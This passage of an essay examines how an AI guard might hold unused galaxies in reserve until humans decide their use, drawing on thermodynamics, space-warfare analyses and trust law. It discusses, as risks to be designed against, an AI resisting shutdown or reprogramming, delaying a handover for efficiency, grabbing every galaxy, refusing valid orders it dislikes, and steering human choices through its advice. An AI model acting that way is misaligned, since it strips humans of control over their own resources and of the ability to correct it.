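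But before it reaches this stage, a civilization can build an insulated container around some empty space, trapping the background radiation inside, and use this as a second reservoir. The temperature difference between the two reservoirs can power more erasures, and the entropy goes into radiation that the civilization controls. It can repeat this as long as it can find matter to build containers.

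Waiting therefore becomes worthwhile only when two conditions hold. The civilization must control all the matter it can reach well enough to stop heat from flowing wastefully within that matter or out to the sky. It must also have brought that matter to equilibrium by using up every difference in temperature or composition. Today's universe, full of burning stars, is far from equilibrium.

Even then, there may be no gain. The toy model treats the sky as an unlimited heat bath, but in the far future there will be so few photons left that exchanging heat with it will be extremely slow. No insulation is perfect, and atoms have a finite size. Even a tiny photon mass could matter at such low temperatures, where typical energies are around 10⁻³⁵ electronvolts, and experiments rule out only masses above about 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts.

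### Leaks and slow computers

The claim that early use takes nothing away from later use is exactly true only for ideal machines. Real ones leak heat into the sky, and heat that escapes at 3 K can't be used later at a much lower temperature. In the two-block example, the engine makes about 10²² early erasures, while the energy in the blocks could power more than 10⁵⁵ erasures at the end. If running the engine now caused more than about one part in 10³³ of the heat to leak away, the leak would prevent more erasures than the engine had made. So if the enormous late bonus is real, someone who cares only about the total number of erasures should be very careful about running anything early.

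This doesn't justify simply going dormant, because a dormant civilization still loses energy. A hot block loses heat whether or not its owner is active, and a star radiates away far more energy than any careful machine would. Someone who believed in the bonus from waiting would have to start by enclosing or dismantling the stars, which would take centuries or more of heavy work now. Using starlight that would otherwise escape also doesn't reduce what is available later, since nobody can recover that light in a trillion years.

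There is a better physical argument for being slow. Besides erasing errors, a computer has to overcome something like friction to push each step forward, and this cost falls as the step gets longer. Errors pile up over time, so their cost per step rises. If a step lasts a time *t*, its total entropy cost has the form

*a*/*t* + *bt*,

where *a* depends on friction and *b* on how often errors occur. The cost is lowest at *t* = √(*a*/*b*). A civilization short of negentropy but rich in hardware would run at that speed. As Hanson, in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, explains, this is a reason to compute slowly but to start as soon as possible.

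Bennett and colleagues also point out that an ideal refrigerator wastes no energy, because the temperature difference it creates can drive an engine that recovers the work. A civilization that wants a cold computer can therefore cool one now. This corrects the aestivation paper's argument that cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings necessarily wastes energy, which would make it best to wait for a naturally cold sky.

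### How the dispute stands

Sandberg told Bennett and colleagues that their summary of his argument was fair, and he and his co-authors answered questions by email while the model was being built. They did not endorse the model, and they don't appear to have published a reply. Two months after the critique appeared, 80,000 Hours put a notice above Wiblin and Harris's interview warning that the theory had been "strongly disputed".

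Later work is mostly about computing efficiently in the present universe. *Slysh haloes* (2026) proposes searching for the faint glow of very cold computers that are already running. It notes that the benefit of aestivation is disputed, and that even dormant civilizations need machinery that works now. A cold radiator needs a large surface because the heat it emits per unit area is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Cooling a computer from 300 K to 3 K cuts the energy needed for each erasure by a factor of 100, but radiating the same power then requires 100 million times the area. The paper argues that thin films made from asteroid debris could supply much of this area with a modest amount of material.

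That is the best design if energy is the scarce resource. If mass is scarcer, Wright (2023) finds in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that a civilization gets the most from its material by building small, hot structures close to the star.

Some places are already colder than the sky. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K, and Sandberg and colleagues mention such holes as an alternative place to put heat for the next 520 billion years, until the sky becomes colder than they are. Gurses also lists black holes among the few things that would let a civilization do better than the limit set by today's sky. In principle, they offer a gain of more than a factor of 10¹⁶ without any waiting. But even a very large black hole is tiny compared with a galaxy, so a computer nearly as cold as the hole could shed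 heat into it only very slowly.

The critics have the stronger argument. Their main point follows from the second law, and the aestivation paper partly concedes it in saying that a civilization could erase information by using up something other than energy if it found a suitable store "naturally untapped". Stars and cold gas are such a store. This leaves only a possible bonus from the original claim, at the very end, after everything else has been used, and nobody has shown that the bonus would exist in a realistic model of the universe.

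### What this means for a reserve

A guard that leaves its galaxies untouched can't justify waiting on the grounds that they will be worth more in a colder universe. The stars keep radiating negentropy into space in the meantime, and the cosmic background cools far too slowly to make up for the loss. Its temperature falls by about 0.007% over a million years of human reflection, and by about 7% over a billion years. The case for a reserve has to rest on what humans might learn while they wait.

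An aestivator wakes when the sky cools to a certain temperature, whatever anyone has decided by then, while a reserve ends when humans make their decision. That could be in 50 years or in a million, and they may want the resources at once. An AI instructed to hand over a galaxy at the most efficient moment could delay the handover for a trillion years and still be following its instructions. To rule this out, the mandate would need to make the human decision the only trigger for release.

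Choosing to aestivate would itself be a decision about use. It makes sense for people who want as much computation as possible, or as much of anything else that consumes negentropy. Bennett and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to a civilization that wants to rearrange galaxies as works of art. But aestivation does nothing for people who want to live under the stars that are shining now, or who want to leave some galaxies wild. An AI that kept its reserve dormant for a trillion years for efficiency would have decided against these people.

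The physics also gives a holder a motive to take more. In the critics' model, even cold, inert matter is useful, because a civilization can use it to build containers that trap radiation, which then absorbs the civilization's entropy. The final bonus, if there is one, comes only after a civilization controls everything it can reach. An AI that wanted to get the most out of its reserve would therefore have a reason to claim every galaxy and leave nothing for latecomers, the kind of claim hardest to defend to anyone else. Thermodynamics doesn't limit the AI's share, so the people who write its mandate would have to set a limit.

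Under the original hypothesis, there would be less reason to claim distant galaxies. If waiting multiplied the value of matter by 10³⁰, a single planet would supply more computation than the whole universe could provide today, and people with limited wants could stay at home. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge this but call it risky, because a more expansive civilization might arrive during the wait. Hanson argues that a holder who fears such rivals can't safely go fully dormant.

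## What it takes to guard an unused region

A holder that can't safely go fully dormant has to keep a guard running. If the guard only watches and repairs itself, a gigawatt of power may be plenty. Stopping an intruder takes force, and how much depends on who the intruder is.

### Whom the guard has to stop

The first intruders would probably come from the group that set up the reserve. Its members will disagree about how long to wait, and some may want to start using it early. They know where the reserve is and have much the same technology as the guard.

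A new civilization could also arise inside the region. In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilization on Earth during the hundreds of millions of years it has left. If that is right, a guard that waits that long should expect newcomers wherever complex animals already live. Sandberg and colleagues see only a few policies towards them. The owner can prevent such civilizations from emerging, cap their technology, or eventually bring them into its own system. (If somebody already owns our galaxy, our existence shows that they didn't choose the first.)

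An unused region may also need guarding against outsiders who are expanding. In 2021, Robin Hanson and three colleagues estimated how far away "grabby" aliens might be. These are civilizations that spread fast, visibly change the places they occupy, and stop anyone else from arising there. Hanson and his colleagues argue that if advanced life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear on long-lived planets far in the future, which makes humans oddly early. Grabby aliens would explain this, because once they have filled the universe nobody new can arise, so everyone who arises does so early.

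The model by Hanson and his colleagues has three parameters: how steeply the birth rate of grabby civilizations rises over time, how common they are, and how fast they spread. They estimate these from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, the date at which humans appeared, and the absence of visible alien regions in our sky. That absence suggests fast expansion, because the light from a fast expander arrives only shortly before the expander does. They estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A civilization that spread out from Earth would meet one after 200 million to 2 billion years.

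Even 30 million galaxies is only 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable. If the model is right, aliens will take nearly everything that probes from Earth could reach, and a large reserve will have neighbours. But the numbers depend on the premise that human earliness needs explaining and that grabby aliens explain it. Someone who thinks small, long-lived stars are bad places for life can reject both. MacAskill's looser guess is that there is around a 50% chance aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if nobody from Earth did.

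Outsiders probably won't arrive for hundreds of millions of years, but a faction from home could launch within years of the guard's launch.

### Monitors, backup copies and threats

The monitors that Sandberg and colleagues would leave behind during dormancy are meant to hold off all of these groups. They wouldn't need to control everything, because a young civilization under the ban on self-replicating probes would still use up its own star, but only that one out of perhaps a hundred billion in its galaxy. There is also an independent reason for the ban. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts Carl Sagan and William Newman's warning that unconstrained replicators could spread through the galaxy like a dangerous infection.

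No single machine will last a billion years, because cosmic rays and tiny meteoroids will eventually destroy it. Sandberg and colleagues propose making backup copies, and cite a proof that a system that keeps adding copies has a nonzero chance of surviving forever, even if the number of copies grows only logarithmically over time.

An example shows why so few copies are enough. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any century, independently of the others, and the survivors replace lost copies before the next century begins. Three copies have a one in a million chance of all failing in the same century, so the system would last about 100 million years on average. Now suppose it adds a fourth copy after ten centuries, a fifth after a hundred, a sixth after a thousand, and so on. Each extra copy makes total loss a hundred times less likely per century, while the period it has to cover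 is only ten times longer. The total risk over all future time is therefore about one in 100,000. After 100 billion years the system would have 12 copies.

The weak assumption in that example is that the copies fail independently. Spare copies protect against meteoroids, but twelve are no safer than one against a design flaw they all share or an enemy who can get into each of them the same way.

Sandberg and colleagues expect an even match when two mature civilizations meet at a border. Each can use only the resources close enough to arrive in time, and for large civilizations those amounts are nearly the same. They can fight, settle on a boundary, or merge if their goals allow it. A civilization saving its resources for later would fight only to prevent a larger loss, and it could make a scorched-earth threat instead. That threat would deter only invaders who want the resources. An invader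 who wants the defender to have less, perhaps because it expects the defender to create suffering, would be glad to see the threat carried out.

The expansion of space eventually cuts galaxy clusters off from one another permanently. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical cluster becomes isolated after about 120 billion years. From then on, a guard needs to watch only for threats from inside the cluster.

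### The cost of removing a newcomer

Defenders have all their industry around them, while an attacker has to carry everything across space. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this comparison changes when the target is inside someone else's territory. A call for help spreads outward at the speed of light and reaches an ever larger shell of the surrounding civilization, so the reinforcements sent grow with the square of the time elapsed.

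To see which effect wins, they use a model of combat by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which each side destroys the other at a rate proportional to its own numbers. The newcomer holds a sphere of radius *r*, with a value proportional to *r*³. Let *α* be the newcomer's firepower and *η* the efficiency with which the attackers transport their forces. The paper says that the newcomer can hold out for a time

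*t* ∝ *α*^(1/2) *r*^(2/3) *η*^(−1/2),

and that the cost to the attackers grows as *t*³, which is proportional to *r*². Doubling the radius would then multiply the prize by eight and the cost by only four. Small newcomers would be the ones not worth attacking, and the paper concludes that it may be rational to overlook them, or else to make sure they never appear.

The exponent of *r* looks like a slip. The newcomer's forces are proportional to *r*³, so they destroy attackers at a rate *αr*³, while new attackers arrive at a rate *ηt*². The attackers can't build up until arrivals outpace losses, which happens at

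*t* = (*αr*³/*η*)^(1/2) = *α*^(1/2) *r*^(3/2) *η*^(−1/2).

This matches the paper's exponents for *α* and *η* but gives *r*^(3/2) where the paper has *r*^(2/3). The resources needed to remove a newcomer then grow as *r*^(9/2), so doubling the radius multiplies them by about 23 and the prize by eight. That reverses the advice, because a guard can stop a small newcomer with few resources but would soon need too many if it waited.

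The model crudely assumes that all the newcomer's forces can fight at once, however far apart they are. But it illustrates that the guard is sometimes the attacker, since whatever makes territory easy to hold also protects a breakaway colony that has fortified itself inside the reserve.

### Whether distance favours the defender

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the fullest case for defence dominance in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. A mature civilization controls each galaxy and all of its energy. He assumes that known physics holds and that the two sides are roughly equal in strength.

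Lasers are the most frightening weapon because they arrive without warning. A galaxy-wide array that focused 10³⁵ watts on Earth would deliver enough energy within a few milliseconds to blow it apart. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes just as long to arrive. It can hit a star or planet on a predictable orbit, but it will almost certainly miss anything that has changed course at random in the meantime.

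Projectiles at close to light speed can steer as they approach, so they can hit moving targets, but the defender may see them coming. If it spots the launch, the warning time in years is

*d* × (1/*v* − 1),

where *d* is the distance in light years and *v* the speed as a fraction of light speed. From Andromeda this gives about 280,000 years at 90% of light speed and 25,000 years at 99%. The defender doesn't have to destroy a projectile, only blind it and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did.

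Invaders who want to take territory have to slow down, which points their engines straight at the defender, and a large fleet might have to brake for thousands of years. If this lets first arrivals keep what they take, how the universe is divided depends mostly on the settlement phase. Wiblin, in an account of Millidge's essay for 80,000 Hours, puts the length of that phase at a few million years.

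Millidge notes that the defender's advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars, where the information used to aim a laser is only years or centuries old and the defender has less time to react. The advantage also shrinks if the defender has clustered everything around fixed points. *Colder wars* (Branwen, 2009) reaches nearly the opposite view by considering attacks on planets. Asteroids could come from any direction, defenders would struggle to detect them, and the victims might never learn whom to blame. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because planets are the sort of target that Millidge would advise everyone to leave.

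An empty reserve fits neither picture well. The defender Millidge considers safe has taken its stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats. A guard with orders to leave the stars alone can't do that. But an attacker who wants the stars has no reason to shoot at them, and there are no cities to hit, so the only useful targets are the guard's own machines, which can be small, scattered and mobile.

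The main weakness of a guard in an unused region is its lack of industry. Millidge's defender wins because it has a galaxy's worth of factories and lasers already in place. A guard that has built almost nothing has only raw material and a head start. I worry more about small replicators in an empty galaxy than in a crowded one, since an empty galaxy would have unwatched asteroids everywhere.

 A probe with a 30-gram payload, like the one Armstrong and Sandberg designed, would also brake far less visibly than a fleet.

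### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's nightwatchman proposal of August 2026 starts from the problem that, under defence dominance, outsiders cannot restrain a star system because they cannot conquer it. A rogue colony could burn resources in a race for territory or create suffering on an astronomical scale. It might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would destroy all matter in a bubble growing at light speed. Forethought cites one estimate of about 25% for the chance that a mature civilization could do this deliberately.

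Punishment from a distance would come too late. Forethought notes that empires on Earth have held together when messages took up to about three months, while news of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years. Enforcement therefore has to be in place locally before anyone breaks a rule.

Since every probe would carry a guard, launches might have to wait until people had settled the guard's rules. Slow probes and probes that can't replicate could safely launch without one. But the guards must be ready before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory, because colonists with a head start might outrun or overpower a guard that came later.

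The guard keeps its advantage over the colony partly by checking that every new superintelligent AI either shares the guard's aims or cannot interfere with it. It stops probes that don't carry a copy of the guard and enforces rules against wasteful racing. The guard, or a delegate it trusts, also audits how colonists use computers and other resources. People in different systems who want to trade can ask their guards to enforce the contract. Forethought is less sure about letting guards collect taxes for public goods.

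Legitimate authorities could send the guards updates, for example after a universal vote for a new prohibition. The guards could also switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable system and the galaxies have drifted out of contact, because a disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest. But switching them off would also end their protection against suffering.

Forethought credits a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with the idea. A separate proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about something very similar in 2022.

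Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures, over all systems and all time, should be well below one. With 10²¹ stars, the chance of failure at each would have to be far below one in 10²¹. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will make this possible.

It also lists serious drawbacks. The scheme is a lock-in event, so a bad code could last indefinitely. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while rogue groups will get around one that is too narrow or too easy to change. Extensive surveillance would make life worse for people who value privacy or self-determination. If all the guards shared a bug, every colony would be exposed at once. Forethought's support also depends on the guarantees of a narrow remit mentioned earlier. A further question is whether an AI's goals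 would stay fixed for that long.

### The same guard in an empty region

The nightwatchman governs places where people live. Without any inhabitants, some of its duties disappear and others get harder.

| Duty | Settled system | Empty reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Keep superior force | Over colonists whose industry it can limit | Over outsiders whose industry it can't reach |
| Monitor industry and new AIs | Constant and intrusive | Little to monitor unless a newcomer arises |
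| Control probes | Mainly departures | Mainly arrivals |
| Audit computing, enforce contracts | Yes | Nothing to audit or enforce |
| Receive updates | From authorities that may include colonists | From distant authorities only |
| Expire | Once galaxies are out of contact | Only after release |

The privacy objection mostly goes away in an unused region because there are no inhabitants for the guard to watch, but there are also none to notice if it malfunctions. The largest difference is that the guard can't stop a distant rival from growing, whereas a nightwatchman stays ahead of its colony by stopping the colony from growing too strong.

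How much the guards' designs should vary also depends on whether the region is empty. Suppose every design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If all the guards share one design, there is a 1% chance that they all fail. With a hundred independent designs, each guarding a hundredth of the systems, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. The single design is safer if one failure could let a colony destroy the universe, but the hundred designs are much better if one failure only means losing a hundredth of a reserve.

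Switching off the guard early makes less sense for a region held for later human decision. Once galaxies lose contact, outsiders can no longer get in, but a species that evolves inside could still take everything before humans have decided what to do with it.

### Whether a minimal claim can stay minimal

This suggests an argument against minimal claims. A guard secures a region only if it can stop the strongest challenger it is likely to meet, and that challenger may own millions of galaxies. To match it, the guard would have to turn the material it is protecting into weapons, spy far beyond its border, and perhaps attack rivals before they grew too strong. The neighbours would see this and arm themselves, so the guard would need still more force, and after enough rounds the reserve would become a military base.

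A similar spiral may already exist in Earth orbit. In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, Townsend argues that a mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage is driving an arms race there. So a guard may face pressure to expand even if defence is easier than attack, as long as its neighbours believe the opposite.

One guard machine per galaxy is not enough. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like ours, so a replicator that landed unseen could build a large industry long before a machine on the far side could reach it. Guarding a galaxy therefore probably requires a machine at nearly every star. This multiplies the number of machines by a hundred billion, but at a gigawatt per star they would still use a negligible share of the stars' energy.

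Defence dominance answers the part about matching the challenger's strength. Suppose the region is worth *V*, the guard spends *D* of that on defences, and an invader has to spend *k* times as much as the guard to win. Invasion costs *kD* and gains at most *V* − *D*, so it doesn't pay once

*D* ≥ *V*/(*k* + 1).

The defence needed depends on the region's value, however much the invader owns elsewhere. If *k* is 999, the guard needs to use a thousandth of the region's resources. If *k* is 1, so that attack and defence take equal resources, it has to use half, and the objection succeeds. Nobody knows what *k* would be, and the formula doesn't apply to an invader willing to lose more than it gains. The guard also has an incentive to claim more, because the defender's advantage grows with distance. It is safer holding a whole galaxy than sharing one with a rival a few light years away.

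With early warning, a guard needn't build its defences in advance. It can keep sensors, designs and a few factories, and arm only when a rival is coming. If arming takes as long as the 31 years that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for a Dyson swarm, then by the formula for warning time, a guard would have enough notice of a launch at 90% of light speed from at least 280 light years away, or at 99% from about 3,100. Waiting to arm therefore works well between galaxies but badly between neighbouring stars. Millidge thinks an attacker could hide its launches among its other industry, which might leave the defender only decades or centuries to respond, a small margin. The mandate would also have to specify when the guard may arm and what it must dismantle afterwards, or each false alarm would leave the reserve a little more militarised.

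Agreement before launch works best against challengers from Earth, who are also the most urgent threat. If every probe from Earth carries a guard that respects the reserve, no faction can send a fleet against it. MacAskill describes how rival countries could make such a treaty binding by aligning all their military and law-enforcement AIs with it and letting each side verify the other's. Verification would require reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, and nobody has yet perfected methods for doing so. Agreement with outsiders has to wait until contact, though two holders who both want to save their resources would have good reason to settle on a border.

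None of these replies covers a species that evolves inside the reserve. It is too close for distance to help, and nobody can make a treaty with it in advance. The guard can confine it with little effort only while it is young, which probably means before it has threatened anyone. If the mandate doesn't specify how many stars such a species may keep, the guard will decide by force.

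## What it means to hold a claim open for humans

A mandate to hold a galaxy "for humans" doesn't specify which humans count, how the guard would recognise their decision, or what it should do if they never make one. Lawyers have for centuries dealt with similar questions about land and money, and their answers depend on the role in which someone holds the property.

### Owner, agent or trustee

If an AI owned the reachable galaxies in its own right, humans would get only what it chose to give them. It might give them a galaxy one day, but they would have no right to it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers this a likely outcome. In that essay, the AIs keep humanity alive out of slight goodwill, much as people might not want to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took trivial resources.

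An agent acts for a principal, who can give it new orders or dismiss it. Its authority normally ends when the principal dies, which is a problem when guarding a claim may take a million years. A government or company can outlive its members, but then the agent serves whoever runs that body, and they could order it to start mining at any time.

A trustee manages property for the benefit of other people, on terms set by the trust's founder. Some of those people may not have been born yet. Once the trust exists, the founder can't change the terms just by giving orders, unless the terms allow it.

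Suppose the government that launched a guard orders it, 200 years later, to turn the reserve into weapons factories. An owner would comply if that suited its plans, and an agent would obey. A trustee would check whether its terms gave the government that power, and would refuse if the reserve was for all of humanity. The reserve proposal needs a trustee. But a trustee that can refuse its makers has more discretion than an agent, and a mistake in its terms is harder to fix.

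### What trust law would ask of the holder

A trust needs someone who can enforce it. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a will left property to the bishop for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved of. An English court held that the trust failed because there was nobody in whose favour a judge could order the bishop to carry it out. An instruction to hold a galaxy for whatever humans eventually think best is about as vague. Charitable trusts don't need named beneficiaries, since they serve the public and an official such as the attorney general can enforce them. A reserve for humanity would need a similar official, with the means to correct whatever guards the reserve if it goes wrong.

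Many legal systems also limit how long a private trust can tie up property. Under the traditional English rule, a future interest was valid only if it was certain from the start to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone already alive. England now allows 125 years for most trusts, in which time a probe at half the speed of light would travel about 62 light years. Some American states allow a thousand years or set no limit. These limits are meant to stop the dead from controlling what the living do with property, not to prevent long duration itself, since charitable trusts can last indefinitely. A mandate that leaves the whole choice to later people largely avoids this problem, but one that restricts which uses they may choose does not.

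Another English rule, from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), lets beneficiaries end a trust early and take the property, whatever the founder wanted, if they are all adults of sound mind and all agree. The beneficiaries of a trust for all future humans could never do this, because some of them would always be unborn. The mandate would have to let the people of some period decide on behalf of everyone after them. Otherwise the guard could refuse every order on the grounds that not all the beneficiaries had consented.

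The ban on self-dealing is stricter than ordinary honesty. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hold the new lease for the child, because trustees who could keep what their beneficiaries failed to get would have little reason to try hard for them. An AI that could keep any galaxy humans hadn't claimed by a certain date would have the same conflict of interest. It would gain if humans quarrelled or died out, so it should not benefit from whatever the mandate provides for unclaimed galaxies.

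Courts can also redirect a charitable trust whose purpose has become impossible, under a doctrine called cy-près, from the old French for "as near as possible". Francis Jackson of Boston left money to turn public opinion against slavery, but the United States abolished slavery before the case over his will was decided. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the Massachusetts court approved using the money to help people who had been freed. If humans died out, a guard would face a similar problem without a judge to consult. It might decide that the nearest substitute was a later intelligent species on Earth, or the AIs that humans had made, or that there was none. Its makers could rank these possibilities before launch, so that humans would at least have made the choice.

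### Whether an AI could be the trustee today

An AI can't be a trustee under current law. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems have no legal rights or duties and are the property of the companies that create them. Corporations can own property and act as trustees, so for now a company or public body would have to be the legal holder, and the guard would be its equipment. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law would let someone put an AI in control of a limited liability company with no human members, though other lawyers dispute this. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating an AI as a legal person.

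If a company is the trustee, the legal duties bind the company and not the machine. Its directors could break the trust by reprogramming the guard, at least until the guard was too far away. The company might also be dissolved. In England, its property, including any guard it owned, would then usually pass to the Crown.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. They expect that a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and would switch off or reprogram the AI it has. The AI would have reason to resist, and each side would do best by disabling the other first. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little when it already expects to be shut down. A general promise of peace wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it, the other wouldn't be around to sue. Each small, enforceable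 bargain, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure, would make both sides richer and give them more to lose from a fight.

This reasoning doesn't apply well to a reserve. Handing over a galaxy is a single enormous transfer, made after a long wait by the party that controls everything, so it resembles the unenforceable promise of peace more than a small trade. It is also close to zero-sum, since humans gain what the AI gives up. Property rights would help by giving the AI assets that a court could take, but an AI with its own assets would also have interests that might compete with those of its beneficiaries.

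### Five conditions for an open claim

The law can say what a holder owes to others, but it can't guarantee that anybody will still be able to make the choice. A claim is open for a group of people at a given time only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone is entitled to decide for the group.
2. That person or body can make a decision that the guard can recognise.
3. The decision can reach the guard.
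4. The guard will obey it.
5. Nothing has narrowed the options in the meantime.

The claim stays open only if all five conditions hold, so fairly good odds on each aren't enough. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the claim would have only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying open.

### Successors who no longer resemble us

After a million years, the people who want to give the order may have redesigned their bodies and minds, or may live inside computers. A guard would need a test for whether they still count as the humans its mandate refers to.

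If the guard releases the reserve only to descendants of humans, it has to decide whether a copy of someone's brain is a descendant, and an AI that learned from human writing could claim to be one too. If claimants must resemble present-day humans, people lose the reserve by changing themselves. The guard would then put pressure on human development from millions of light years away, without having been instructed to.

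*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines the "future of humanity" more broadly, to include all the minds and developments that originate in modern human civilization, even if none of them is biologically human. It excludes alien AIs unless people within that civilization understand them properly and endorse them on reflection. This definition is appealing, but a guard applying it would have to judge how well distant people had understood an alien AI and whether they had reflected enough.

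Succession by appointment is easier to check. Each group of decision-makers names the next, and the guard follows the chain of records without judging anybody's nature. But a group that seizes power once can name its own successors from then on. The guard can't fix this alone, though it could require a new group to serve for some centuries before releasing anything, which would give others time to object.

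### Orders from rival factions

Suppose half of humanity wants to fill the galaxies with digital minds, the other half wants to leave them wild, and both send orders to the guard. If the guard picks the side it prefers, it isn't holding the galaxies open for humanity.

Giving each person one vote fails if one side can copy its members, since a faction that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after a decade. Requiring unanimity lets a single holdout keep the reserve closed forever, which would break Kant's rule against putting usable things permanently beyond use. Giving each faction half of the galaxies works if they mainly care about their own share, but not if one believes the other will use its half to create enormous suffering.

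A guard could avoid judging the politics by accepting only orders with enough valid signatures. Suppose there are nine keyholders and any six can authorise a release. Any two sets of six share at least three members, so the guard can receive contradictory valid orders only if at least three keyholders sign both. However, if four keys are lost, nobody can release the reserve. The keyholders therefore need a way to appoint replacements, and news of each appointment has to reach the guard. They also need to replace the signature system before anyone learns to forge it, because the guard can verify a new system only by signatures made under the old one.

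Distance creates another difficulty. If the factions live in different places, the nearer one's order can arrive first even if it was sent later. A guard could wait, say, a thousand years before acting on any order it receives. In a nearby galaxy, this would give the senders a thousand years to change their minds, however long the message took, because a cancellation travels at the same speed as the order. The wait would protect a more distant faction only if it was less than a thousand light years further from the guard.

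### The last date for an order

An order takes 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and a guard there that asks a question has to wait 5 million years for the answer. Like Millidge's attacker, the people who give the order are working from old information, which is 5 million years out of date by the time the order arrives. They can allow for this by writing conditions into the order, for example that the guard should start mining only if no life has appeared, but the guard still has to use judgment in applying each condition.

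Andromeda at least stays in contact, because it belongs to the Local Group. For galaxies outside the group, Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years, in today's distances, sets a last date for orders. If the expansion from now on is roughly exponential, growing by a factor of 2.7 every 17 billion years, that limit shrinks at the same rate. The last order to a galaxy at distance *d*, measured in billions of light years, must therefore leave Earth within about

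17 × ln(16.5/*d*)

billion years. The table gives rough results.

| Distance today (light years) | Order sent now arrives in | Last order must leave within |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (Andromeda) | 2.5 million years | No limit from expansion |
| 50 million | 50 million years | 99 billion years |
| 1 billion | 1.1 billion years | 48 billion years |
| 8.2 billion | 12 billion years | 12 billion years |
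| 15 billion | 41 billion years | 1.6 billion years |

These results roughly match the estimate by Sandberg and colleagues that the Local Group will be entirely separate from the surrounding supercluster in 100 billion years. The farthest galaxies can be held in reserve for a much shorter time.

The practical deadline for sending an order is earlier than the last column suggests, because an order sent at the last moment takes almost forever to arrive. If people wait a billion years before sending an order to the galaxy 15 billion light years away, it arrives about 17 billion years later than if they had sent it immediately. Waiting a million years delays its arrival by only about 11 million years.

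For most galaxies, a million years of reflection wouldn't even keep the guard waiting. If a probe travels at a fraction *v* of light speed and people make up their minds *τ* years after launch, their message catches up with it at a distance of

*d* = *vτ*/(1 − *v*)

light years, ignoring the expansion of space. With a million years of reflection, the message overtakes a probe at 99% of light speed after 99 million light years, and one at half light speed after only a million, well short of Andromeda. In practice, a tiny probe in flight might not pick up such a faint signal, so Earth would have to keep repeating it until the probe had landed and built a proper receiver.

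After a long reflection, humans could still send orders to distant galaxies, but they could not hold a conversation with the guards there. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization may have to settle its expansion plans early and be unable to renegotiate them later. They suggest leaving room for alternative theories of value in case the original one is mistaken. Wills can include a similar provision, called a "gift over", which says where the property goes if the first gift fails. A reserve needs such a clause in case orders can no longer reach it, because otherwise its guards would go on protecting it when no one could claim it.

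Humans could avoid the deadline by settling in the same group of galaxies as the reserve, where gravity would keep the reserve within their reach. But the settlers would eventually lose contact with Earth, so the mandate would have to specify whether they could then decide alone.

### Orders the guard thinks are mistaken

Even if the AI's goals never change, it may receive a valid order that it considers terrible. For example, a dictator may have captured six of the nine keyholders, or humans may have freely agreed to burn a galaxy as a fireworks display.

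A guard that obeys every valid order will hand the galaxy to a dictator, but if it refuses whenever it disagrees, humans will get only the choices it approves of. The mandate could instead let the guard refuse only because of defects in how people reached the decision, such as forged signatures or evidence of coercion. The guard would then refuse a dictator who had coerced people into agreeing, but it would let people use the galaxy for fireworks if they had freely decided to. Many people would find that hard to accept, but it follows from leaving the choice to humans. The people who write the mandate could also rule out certain uses before launch, though this would bind everyone who comes later.

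Coercion is also hard to establish from another galaxy, because the guard sees only the messages that reach it, and a dictator could control those too. The best protection may be safeguards at home that make it hard for anyone to capture all the keyholders at once.

### People who rely on the holder's advice

Humans may come to seriously consider fewer choices for a galaxy even if the AI guarding it leaves it physically intact. They will know little about the galaxy beyond what that AI reports, and they may ask the same AI, or a copy on Earth, what to do with it. If they always follow the advice, the AI has in effect decided what the galaxy is for, even though humans gave the final approval.

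English courts deal with a similar problem under the doctrine of undue influence. If someone who trusts an adviser makes the adviser a surprisingly large gift, the court presumes that the gift wasn't freely made. The adviser then has to show that it was, often by proving that the giver had independent advice. A mandate could likewise invalidate any decision that gave the AI holding the claim more power or time, unless humans had taken independent advice. Suitable advisers might be hard to find, since AIs from different companies can share the same mistakes, and an adviser would need a telescope or probe that the holder doesn't control to check a report from another galaxy.

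The record of past decisions wouldn't show whether people had become too dependent on the AI. If they followed its advice for 10,000 years, the advice might have been excellent, or they might have stopped thinking for themselves. Regularly asking them to decide some questions without the AI would be more informative, and would keep them in practice.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

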